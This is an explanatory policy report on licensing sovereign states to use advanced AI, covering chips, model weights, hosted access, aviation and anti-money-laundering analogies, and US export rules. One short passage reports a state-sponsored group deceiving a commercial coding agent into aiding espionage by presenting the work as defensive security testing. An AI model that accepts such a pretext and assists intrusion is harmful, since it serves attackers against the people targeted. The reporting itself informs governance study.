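# Licensing sovereign states to use advanced AI

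## What would it mean to license a state to use AI?

Most governments that want advanced AI have to get it from abroad. A handful of firms in the United States and China build the most capable models, general-purpose systems that can write software, analyse documents and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind such systems at about 90 per cent. Ministries elsewhere buy or rent from these firms and their chip suppliers, and some already have to accept conditions.

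Licensing a state would make such conditions formal and apply them to the state itself. A licensee state may use advanced AI only on terms set by a licensor, which could be the supplier state (the one whose law controls the export of the technology), a group of states, an international body or a firm. The licensor checks how the licensee uses the technology and can withdraw permission. The idea comes from domestic law, where licence holders are usually people or companies under the authority of a government and its courts. A sovereign state is an unusual licensee because it has no such authority above it.

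### The five parts of a licence

An ordinary licence has five parts, which a radio station's licence illustrates. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the licensor, and the company that runs the station is the licensee. The licence sets conditions, including technical limits that keep stations from interfering with one another. The FCC also checks for violations. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), written by a former FCC chairman, describes vehicles that search for unlicensed signals with direction-finding equipment, and a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a shop-bought transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Finally, the FCC can revoke the licence, after which it is illegal for the company to broadcast.

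Licensing depends on a general ban. A licence lets its holder do something that the law forbids to everyone else, so it gives the licensor power only over people or states that cannot do the same thing without one.

The rules for revoking a licence depend on the law behind it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a US court might require the government to give an AI company a hearing before ending its licence, unless the danger to the public is immediate. By contrast, the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, allow it to revise, suspend or revoke export licences without notice.

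Most proposals to license AI focus on its developers. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the life of a model into hardware, training and deployment and suggests that a regulator could license each stage. Microsoft might need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to release it to customers. The conditions would include secure facilities, tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring after release. A licence for a state has to deal with end use, meaning what the state does with the AI it receives. A regulator can test a model before release, but there is no comparable test for what a defence ministry will later do with it.

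Foreign governments do not formally hold today's export licences either. In export transactions, BIS makes the exporter the licensee and holds it responsible for the proper use of the licence. BIS's *Issuance of licenses* also requires the exporter to tell the foreign recipient which conditions apply to it. So when an American chipmaker ships processors to a foreign ministry, the chipmaker is the licensee and the ministry is a party named in the paperwork. The ministry can break a condition, but BIS has more power over the chipmaker than over the ministry. Licensing the state would make the ministry, or the government behind it, the licensee instead of the chipmaker.

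### Chips, weights and hosted access

What the licensor can do afterwards depends heavily on what it supplied. Training builds a model by having thousands of chips process enormous amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions, as when a health service uses AI to read X-rays. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running an advanced model takes much less computing than creating one, so many more actors can use such a model than could build it. Serving a whole country still takes a lot of hardware. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so a supplier who ships them for inference cannot rule out training by looking at the hardware.

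AI chips, the specialised processors that do this work, have a great advantage for a licensor because they are physical objects. Someone can count them, record their serial numbers and visit the building later to check that they are still there. Once the buyer has the chips, the supplier's remaining leverage is mostly its ability to withhold repairs, software updates and the next generation of hardware, which matters because chips lose value quickly as faster ones appear. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets out a stronger option, in which a chip would need a time-limited cryptographic licence to perform certain work, such as a very large training run. The issuing authority could revoke a licence by declining to renew it. If the chip needed a valid licence for any work, the authority could disable it remotely.

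Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that weights capture what the model has learned, so others who obtain them can reuse or modify it. A supplier who hands over the weights gives up nearly all control, because the recipient can copy them perfectly, run them without any connection to the developer, keep using them after the contract ends, and train away the model's safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to keep lawfully obtained weights, and machines able to run them, so that they do not rely on a distribution channel that a foreign government might close.

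Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, and then there is no licensor. Brookings compares such models to pirate radio. The comparison slightly understates how hard they are to police, because a model running on a ministry's own computers broadcasts no signal that inspectors could trace.

Hosted access is the use of a model over a network while the provider keeps the weights and the machines. The provider can see which account is asking, refuse some requests and close the account. In June 2026 one American developer, facing a government order, switched off its two best models for every user. Hosted access gives the supplier more control than any other form of supply, but watching the requests does not reveal their purpose. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored, using its commercial coding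 agent for espionage. Although every request went through a service Anthropic controlled, the operators had for a time convinced the model that it was doing defensive security testing.

US export law covered chips first, then model weights, then hosted services. The US tightened controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. A January 2025 rule extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 order was the first to restrict access to a running model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the change as a move from controlling things to controlling relationships. Licensing fits hosted access best because a supplier can stop providing a service more easily than it can recover an object it has already delivered.

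### Three ways for a state to hold the licence

"The state" can mean several things on a licence, and what counts as a breach depends on which one the licensor has in mind.

In the simplest case the state is the user. Its ministries or armed forces run the AI themselves, and the conditions bind them. If the licence covers army logistics and the army uses the model to choose targets, the state has broken its own undertaking. The United States has been in this position, with a company setting the terms. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts a dispute in which the US government refused to accept that a company's usage policy could override its own view of what was lawful. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems. Officials were also drafting procurement rules that would require AI vendors to grant the government irrevocable rights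 to any lawful use. Such a permission would have no fifth part, and few governments could get a foreign supplier to agree to it.

A state can also act as guarantor for others. The licence names particular users on its territory, such as a university, a hospital group or a telecoms company, and the government promises the licensor that they will keep to the conditions. Officials call this promise a government-to-government assurance. The government must prevent diversion, which is the movement of a supplied item to a forbidden user, place or purpose, and it answers for a failure even though the named users, not officials, do the computing. A US draft rule of early 2026 took this approach. According to the market research firm TrendForce, which cited Reuters, foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips might have needed assurances between governments before shipment, and installations approaching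 200,000 might have faced on-site inspections. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft that March.

Under jurisdictional certification, an outside body judges whether a country's oversight of AI is good enough. If it is, firms there gain access without being listed individually. Aviation has worked this way for years. Through its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines whether a country can hold its airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, but does not examine the individual airlines. Its inspectors look at eight elements of oversight, including the country's aviation law, the training of its technical staff, its licensing of operators and how it resolves safety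 concerns.

A country that falls short is rated Category 2, which points to weaknesses in areas such as expertise, record-keeping or inspection. The FAA (2019) downgraded Malaysia, which had been in Category 1 since 2003. Costa Rica was also downgraded in May 2019, and its airlines could not establish new flights to the United States, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica's IASA Rating* (2019). A country can be downgraded even if its airlines have done nothing wrong. It can also regain its rating. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists both countries in Category 1 as of April 2025, and Bangladesh in Category 2.

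Trager and colleagues propose something similar for AI, an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions while national regulators oversaw their own firms. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. The scheme would suit a country with thousands of small users. It would not cover the army, because the proposal applies only to civilian AI and excludes systems built under the state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes.

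### Cases that do not fit neatly

A government owns its state-owned companies and can usually tell them what to do, but BIS looks mainly at function when deciding whether they count as government for exports of encryption technology. BIS's *Government end users* covers departments, agencies and other bodies that perform governmental functions, along with state corporations that make or distribute certain military goods. It excludes utilities, banks, telecoms companies and public civilian hospitals. This distinction is awkward to apply to HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company aiming for 2,200 megawatts of data-centre capacity. When such a company sells computing to banks, it resembles a telecoms firm and the state is at most its guarantor, but when it runs the interior ministry's systems, the state is the user. One company can do both in the same week, so the licence has to depend on the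 work it is doing.

A foreign-run data centre, such as one that an American cloud company owns and operates abroad, does not make the host government a user merely by being on its territory. But the host controls the roads, the power supply and the police, and could seize the machines. A licensor would therefore want it to act as guarantor, promising to leave the site alone and keep others out. If the host's own ministries rent computing there, they become users too, and their own government could seize the off switch for the hosted service they use. Such arrangements are common. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about seventy per cent of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

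A state may use AI through a private contractor whose name is the only one on the account. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* cites press reports that the US military accessed Anthropic's model Claude through a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir during an operation in Venezuela in January 2026. A licence naming only Palantir would have omitted the actual user. It is sensible to treat the state as the user whenever a contractor is doing the state's work, and to treat the contractor's work for other clients separately. To do this, the licensor must be able to find out whose work the contractor is doing.

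### State A

State A is a hypothetical country with no leading AI developer of its own. It wants 100,000 AI chips for a national data centre and hosted access to a foreign model for its health, tax and defence ministries.

By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a cluster of that size costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Each of the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" would hold about as many processors. The cluster could also train a serious model, even if State A says it only wants to run one.

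State A would deal with two licensors. It would need the supplier state's consent to get the chips, although under current US practice the chipmaker would be the formal licensee. It would get hosted access from a model developer, which sets its own terms and is backed by its own government.

Neither of them would treat all the ministries alike. The BIS encryption rules class a national public health regulator as a "less sensitive" government end user and tax and defence ministries as "more sensitive", while public hospitals are not government end users. Those categories were not written for AI, but a licensor sorting State A's request might well start with similar ones. The hospitals could gain access through certification, or as named users with the government as guarantor. The defence ministry could only gain access as the state itself.

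A licence can treat ministries differently if they use AI through hosted access. The provider can give each ministry its own account, set different conditions for each and close one while leaving the others open. This is harder with chips, which would sit in one data centre under one government. The machines that process hospital scans during the day could run the army's software at night.

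## Why license states instead of firms?

Regulators usually license firms, including under the export rules for AI chips, so anyone who proposes licensing states has to explain what that would add. Proponents usually argue that governments can make the firms on their territory obey, that governments are large users of AI themselves and may misuse it, that a firm's licence has no force abroad, and that one government is easier to deal with than thousands of companies. All four claims are partly true, but they hold better for the use of AI than for its development, and most of the detailed proposals focus on development.

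### Testing the four claims

Governments can search firms' offices, fine them and prosecute their managers, which no outside body can do, but many governments lack the specialists to use these powers on AI. Trager and colleagues accept that smaller and poorer countries could not build or maintain a regulator able to examine advanced models. As a comparison from biology, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes a biosecurity organisation's finding that 94 per cent of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research, meaning research whose results could also help someone do harm.

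Other governments may be unwilling to regulate their own firms strictly. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) expects some to go easy on their national champions for security reasons. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that firms are easier to bind than states, because governments often break treaties, while even countries that lag in AI can fine a company like Google billions of dollars. A licensor that relies on a state to control its firms therefore still needs a way to control the state.

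The strongest reason to license states is that governments use AI themselves. A government is unlikely to write a licence that restricts its own conduct, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that national rules sometimes contain exemptions for national security. For example, a country may ban research on biological weapons except when its own government wants to develop countermeasures. They also note that Chinese government bodies published principles for ethical AI while the government used AI for domestic surveillance. If State A's police misuse a model, a licence held by the developer gives the licensor power over the developer but not over the police.

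Most countries can't regulate AI firms abroad. If a country licenses its AI firms strictly, they can move to one that doesn't, and Trager and colleagues worry that governments will compete to attract them by weakening their rules. But the likeliest licensors can already influence foreign firms. Companies throughout the chip supply chain depend on American design software and can lose access to it if they break US controls. The European Union has similar reach through the size of its market. Companies such as Apple and Google adopted its privacy rules to keep their European customers, and those rules have influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries.

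Whether there are fewer firms than states to license depends on the activity. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that regulators could cover the training of the most advanced models by focusing on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member countries, so for training it would be simpler to deal with the firms. Many steps in the AI supply chain also have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield's count assumes that progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing, and it would rise if cheaper methods let many more firms compete.

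When licensing the use of AI, a foreign licensor would find it simpler to deal with State A's government than with each user. Running a model is so cheap that every bank, hospital and town council in the state could be a user, and the licensor could not vet them all.

### What an International AI Organization would certify

Trager and colleagues developed jurisdictional certification in the most detail. Their International AI Organization would ask whether a country had written the international standards into its law, and whether its regulators could reliably enforce them. The standards could require the country to issue licences of its own at three points:

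- Models trained with more than a set amount of computing, for which they suggest 10²⁴ arithmetical operations. The developer would describe the data, hardware and training method to the regulator in advance, and someone would assess the risks.
- Firms that train such models. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed the rules in the past.
- Data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators would account for every chip they bought, refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of ability.

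The first threshold is already low. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took twenty times that amount, and Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the figure over time. State A's planned data centre, with 100,000 chips, would exceed the third threshold by a factor of a hundred. If the government owned the centre, it would be licensing itself.

This arrangement would license both states and firms. Firms would get licences from their own governments, and the international body would examine how those governments issued and enforced them. Trager and colleagues prefer this partly because foreign inspectors inside the most advanced companies could learn how to build their models. They describe national regulators as a "firewall" between the inspectors and the companies.

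A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms directly, while its own government still imposed any penalties. ICAO already gives this kind of help. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

Member states would impose penalties through their own trade laws, because the International AI Organization would have no power to punish anyone. The first penalty would be an import ban, which would depend on where developers had trained the AI behind a product. Suppose a carmaker in State A designs its brakes with an American model. It could still export its cars to member states if the United States were certified, even if State A were not. If it switched to a model trained in State A, it would lose those markets until State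 A was certified.

Customs officers could not tell by looking at brakes which AI models had been used to make them. Sustainably cut wood also looks like any other wood, so sellers of certified timber trade only through certified firms from the forest to the shop. To copy that system, manufacturers would need records of every model that every supplier had used. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they leave most of this problem to future rules.

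Chip export controls are easier to police. A country would need a certificate to buy chips, but the certificate would not guarantee a sale. Members could also adopt the "no undercut" practice of existing export-control groups, which stops a buyer refused by one member from buying from another.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that failed to write the trade restrictions into its law would lose its own certificate. Punishing another state normally also hurts the state that does it, so each government hopes that others will act. Under this rule, enforcement would happen by default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organise. But if one very large market left, others could follow, and the scheme might shrink to voluntary promises or collapse.

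### Why only civilian AI

The proposal leaves out military and intelligence uses for three reasons. Private firms were building most leading systems, and American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Civilian regulation also had working examples to copy. Arms control is slow and often fails, and Trager and colleagues did not want it to delay civilian regulation.

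These are good reasons for starting with civilian AI, but they leave out the strongest part of the case for licensing states. The boundary between civilian and military AI is also unclear. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI by who builds a system, but elsewhere they say the distinction depends on how people apply the technology. If State A's army rents a commercial model, the model is civilian by the first test and military by the second.

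### Making chips depend on conduct

O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, proposed Chips for Peace, which relies more directly on withholding technology. Members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and preventing outsiders from undercutting these efforts. The United States and its allies could enforce this because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

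O'Keefe would check compliance through inspections by the organisation's own experts, reviews of members by other members, and the intelligence services of the most powerful governments. In return, poorer members could choose from benefits such as subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a government might collect chips and model weights and then leave the agreement, which is another reason for a licensor to prefer hosted access.

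O'Keefe also doubts whether states can be trusted to regulate themselves. The scheme works best if private firms do most of the development and governments supervise them in good faith. If governments began building or commissioning the most advanced systems for security reasons, each would be regulating its own project.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to compete over AI as a military technology. They think only one kind of multilateral arrangement has a strong record with such technologies, and they call it NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under NPT+, a few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and stop it from spreading. They compensate everyone else, in the case of AI perhaps with hosted access. The nuclear version also subjects the excluded states to inspections.

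Non-proliferation has practical advantages. Monitoring goods at borders is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country, and powerful states tend to support rules that preserve their lead. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such a regime to erode. Firms and governments that want to sell will press to relax it, as happened in the 1990s when a looser successor replaced the strict Cold War export-control committee. Great powers also have reasons to arm friendly states and overlook their violations. Non-proliferation is a weaker form of licensing because a state's access depends mainly on membership in the club, which good conduct does not guarantee.

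Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is closer to a true licence. Participating countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state until an international agency had found that the state met the agency's safety standards. They could reassess a refused country if it later came into compliance. Few sales would need checking, because these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate Belfield cites. Belfield also thinks that chips improve too fast for a country to stockpile them.

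In practice, policy has graded countries mostly by political alignment. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the short-lived US chip rule of January 2025 divided countries into close allies, those under arms embargoes and a large middle group. That July, the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in AI computing. Under such a condition, either country could lose access for building too much computing capacity, even if it used every chip as promised.

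### How aviation grades countries

ICAO audits governments' oversight of aviation and publishes the results, but it leaves the consequences to its members. The United States imposes many of them. The FAA began to design its programme for rating other governments' oversight after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. The programme once had separate ratings for "conditional" and "unacceptable" oversight, but the FAA merged them in 2000.

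Mexico failed the FAA's safety assessment in May 2021. Its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, according to *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). American airlines also had to stop selling seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names and codes. The FAA offered to help the Mexican authority fix the problems, and it restored Mexico's top rating in September 2023.

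By then Mexican airlines had lost market share. Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) calculated that the three main carriers held about 27 per cent of the market between the two countries in the first half of 2023, down from 32 per cent before the downgrade. The head of Mexico's air transport chamber told Skift (2023) that losses exceeded $1 billion, though the chamber is an industry lobby and has an interest in a large figure. The airline association IATA (2023) also reported higher fares and fewer connections.

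Some of that business went to airlines from the country that had issued the rating. Aviación al Día (2022) reported a study in which American carriers held 71.5 per cent of passenger traffic on scheduled international services, a larger share than before 2019. The study attributed most of the increase to the downgrade but also mentioned the economic crisis. The American share had been even higher in 2021, at 86.4 per cent, and the pandemic makes it hard to say how much of the change the rating caused.

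It is also hard to show that grading countries makes flying safer. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO began, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times more passengers by then. Better aircraft and engines would have brought much of that improvement without any audits.

### How the money-laundering lists work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It examines a country's laws and whether the authorities apply them, and it publishes two lists of countries that fall short. Countries on the "grey list" are under increased monitoring, while for those on the more severe "black list" the FATF asks other governments to act.

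The grey list changes often. In June 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined it, while Algeria and Namibia left (*FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List*, 2026). In October four more countries left, including Bulgaria and Monaco. Vietnam stayed on, and *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that the FATF had put it on notice for slow reform.

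Only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the FATF's black list, and it asks for different treatment of each. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the FATF wants countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and that it specifies four for Iran. For Myanmar, it asks only that banks make closer checks, and it advises governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid or legitimate trade.

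The FATF cannot order a bank to do anything. The US Treasury's financial crimes office tells American banks to consider the lists when they review their policies, and banks and investors decide how cautious to be. Even so, being grey-listed appears to be expensive for a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that it reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

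*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, gives a much smaller estimate, a fall in banking and capital inflows of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. It also reports a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points around the date when the FATF announced each listing, but this comparison could miss part of the effect because firms may start to withdraw during the evaluation. The true cost is uncertain, but both studies found a substantial loss of money.

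Countries do improve their formal compliance with international standards. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. An AI regime would have the same difficulty, because a certifier could count new laws and trained inspectors much more easily than misuse that did not happen.

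### Who pays for a bad grade

A bad grade mostly hurts people who did not cause it. Mexico's airlines lost business because of weaknesses in their regulator. Kida and Paetzold found that grey-listing reduced capital flows to the private sector and other non-official borrowers by 3.8 per cent of GDP, but official flows by only 0.9 per cent. An AI downgrade could hurt State A's software companies and hospitals before it hurt the ministry that broke the rules.

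Defenders can answer that this is how the pressure works, since companies that lose business have a reason to lobby their government, but that answer is weak in a country where companies have no influence. A better response is to limit the harm, as aviation regulators do when they freeze growth without grounding existing flights. A licensor could let State A keep its installed chips and current accounts but refuse new ones. If Belfield is right about how quickly chips become obsolete, the penalty would grow over time, and State A could repair its oversight before its hospitals lost much.

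Another option is to let well-run firms qualify separately, under direct inspection from abroad. This would protect those firms but reduce the pressure on their government. Trager and colleagues raise the related concern that monitoring firms across borders might make certification less attractive to states.

### Politics and the strongest states

Grades can become political, especially when a bad grade benefits the grader's own industry. Aviation has a partial safeguard in that one body writes the standards and others enforce them. The FAA measures foreign authorities against ICAO's minimum standards, not American rules, although its announcement about Mexico did not name the standards the country had failed to meet. The United States is not the only judge, because China and the European Union have their own policies based on ICAO's standards.

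The same safeguard would be harder to set up for AI. Trager and colleagues explain that the permanent members of the UN Security Council largely share an interest in safe aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI regulation diverge somewhat. The researchers also suspect that some governments would use the certifying body to look into rivals' leading companies. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might persuade those countries to join, but it would also give them more say over how every country is assessed.

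The strongest states may also license others while remaining unrestricted themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers had agreed to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They admit that NPT+ would divide the world into haves and have-nots, but argue that it is easier to establish because it protects the position of strong states, and that excluded states could still receive some of the benefits.

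Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement would punish a state by refusing it chips, which could in principle hurt even the United States. O'Keefe notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. But the governments that could cut off these supplies are American partners, and the chip industry depends on American design software, so they would be unlikely to try. An import ban could also affect a leading AI country, because its companies want foreign customers. Of these proposals, only Trager and colleagues' includes one. A ban is hard to police, and smaller certified countries might not dare to use it against the United States either, but it would not depend on a few chip suppliers being willing to act.

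### Repression at home

A certificate could also protect a government that uses AI against its own people. The International AI Organization would mainly assess threats to public safety, because governments agree more about those than about privacy or political freedom. State A could license its developers properly, guard its data centres well and earn its certificate while its security services used imported chips to track dissidents. A company selling software to those services could point to the certificate as a sign that the country was in good standing.

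Licensing firms would not necessarily prevent this. A developer can refuse police customers, but it might prefer the revenue, and the police might buy from someone else. A licence that named the security services as users could at least forbid particular uses. Trager and colleagues also allow for an arrangement in which all countries meet a minimum standard and like-minded ones add stricter rules among themselves, which could include protections against surveillance.

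O'Keefe leaves open whether Chips for Peace should admit only democracies. Promoting democratic uses of AI is a reason to restrict membership, but the dangers of AI are likely to affect countries regardless of their political system, and China already offers technological aid with fewer conditions. Requiring licensed states to protect civil liberties would probably drive away some of the governments the licensor most wanted to monitor.

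## Which governments already hold something like a licence?

Several governments already use American chips or models on terms that someone else set, though nobody calls these arrangements licences for states. Some are lists of approved countries, some are deals between two governments, and in one case a company chose which governments to admit. The United States is the supplier state in all of them and has changed its rules repeatedly since January 2025.

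### The 2025 framework

The most systematic scheme dates from the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. BIS claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the requirement covered chips made in Taiwan as well as in the United States. The framework relaxed the requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries.

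Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Canada and Taiwan, had the easiest terms. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose firms were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Companies from these places could buy chips there without a licence. Their governments signed nothing, but the companies had to certify once that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a leading model.

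Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, stayed under their existing strict rules. BIS set national caps for the middle group of more than a hundred countries.

BIS measured the caps in "total processing performance", a score for a chip's computing speed. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores 15,824. A single buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Exporters needed a licence for larger orders. BIS would normally grant one until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, and would then refuse. It planned to track the total using the purchase orders that exporters had to attach to their applications.

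BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100 per cent if its government assured the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. For State A, this increase of up to 50,000 chips would have decided whether its planned data centre could go ahead under the cap. The data centre's 100,000 chips would have needed the whole of the doubled cap if they were H100s, and faster chips would have exceeded it.

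A data-centre operator that passed a security review could become a "validated end user" with its own allowance, separate from the national cap. Under the version open to companies from most of the world, the allowance in any one country started at 633 million in early 2025 and rose to about 5.1 billion in 2027, or roughly 320,000 H100s. BIS chose these figures to keep each operator's computing about twelve months behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. By 2027 one vetted company could therefore have held about three times as much computing as its government could obtain for the whole country by making a promise. BIS was apparently readier to trust a company whose security it had reviewed than a government that had made a promise.

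Operators from the allied group could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere, but they had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power inside the group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it.

The framework also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally refuse to license exports of these weights to companies from outside the allied group, reasoning that a single diversion could be permanent. The framework did not restrict openly published weights, and it put no new limits on using a model through an app or a programming interface. A government in the middle group could therefore have used the best American models over a network, but it would have had little chance of obtaining a copy of one.

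The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Kharon, a trade and sanctions research company, quoted BIS as saying the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody knows how many governments would have given assurances in exchange for higher ones.

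### Deals with individual governments

After May 2025 most countries could import AI chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still required one for a smaller set of destinations, including the Gulf states. It also required one for companies from embargoed countries wherever their data centres were, and restated this in guidance in May 2026 (BIS, 2026). The Gulf governments were the ones with large orders that needed licences, so they negotiated.

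The Trump administration had already required government-to-government assurances from Saudi Arabia before letting it buy advanced chips, according to an official document that Alper and Nellis described for Reuters in March 2026. The Saudi government also agreed to invest in the United States. Its assurances make it a guarantor for companies such as HUMAIN.

The same document contained a draft rule that would have extended this approach to the rest of the world, with obligations that grew with the size of the installation. Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips might have needed a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer accepted software that stopped anyone from linking them into a larger cluster. Installations of up to 100,000 chips would have required government assurances, and those of up to 200,000 might have brought site visits. For 200,000 or more, officials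 were considering requiring the foreign country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

The draft's main difference from the 2025 framework was that it exempted no group of close allies. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. A Japanese firm that could have bought freely under the earlier framework might have had to ask its government to make a promise to the US government. The draft did not cover model weights.

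Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent diversion to China. But he thought the licence requirements were too broad, and said their global reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. The investment condition gives some support to that concern. Money spent on a data centre in Texas does not protect chips in another country, so the condition works more like a price than a licence term.

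The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules and said it wanted to build on its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). But it withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, and an official told Bloomberg Government that any discussions had been preliminary. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the 2025 framework, according to Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

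### The United Arab Emirates

Four days before Kessler spoke, BIS had given the United Arab Emirates very generous terms. Since 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule published in the US Federal Register, has allowed exporters to send advanced AI chips to Emirati government agencies without a licence. The approval expressly includes the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, and it has no cap or expiry date.

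The UAE government is legally exempt from licensing, but in practice its position resembles that of a licensee, because BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE as a whole and published a list of recipients exempt from it. An exporter can ship chips without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. BIS used the same list to decide who could benefit from Strategic Trade Authorization, an existing exception that lets exporters send some military goods, satellites and other sensitive items without individual licences.

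| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies | Yes | No | Approval runs out on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
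| Other companies | No | No | May apply to join the list |

The first row depends on legal form, whereas the encryption rules depend mainly on function. The army can receive chips without a licence, but a state-owned oil company cannot, although the same government controls both. A ministry's approval does not cover a contractor that runs its servers. If the contractor is itself an end user, it must be on the list, or the exporter needs a licence. This closes the gap left when a licence names only a contractor or only the state behind it.

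BIS did not explain why it trusted agencies more than state-owned corporations. One plausible reason is that the United States has a defence relationship with the agencies, while the corporations have commercial partners in many countries, and some of those partners might want the chips.

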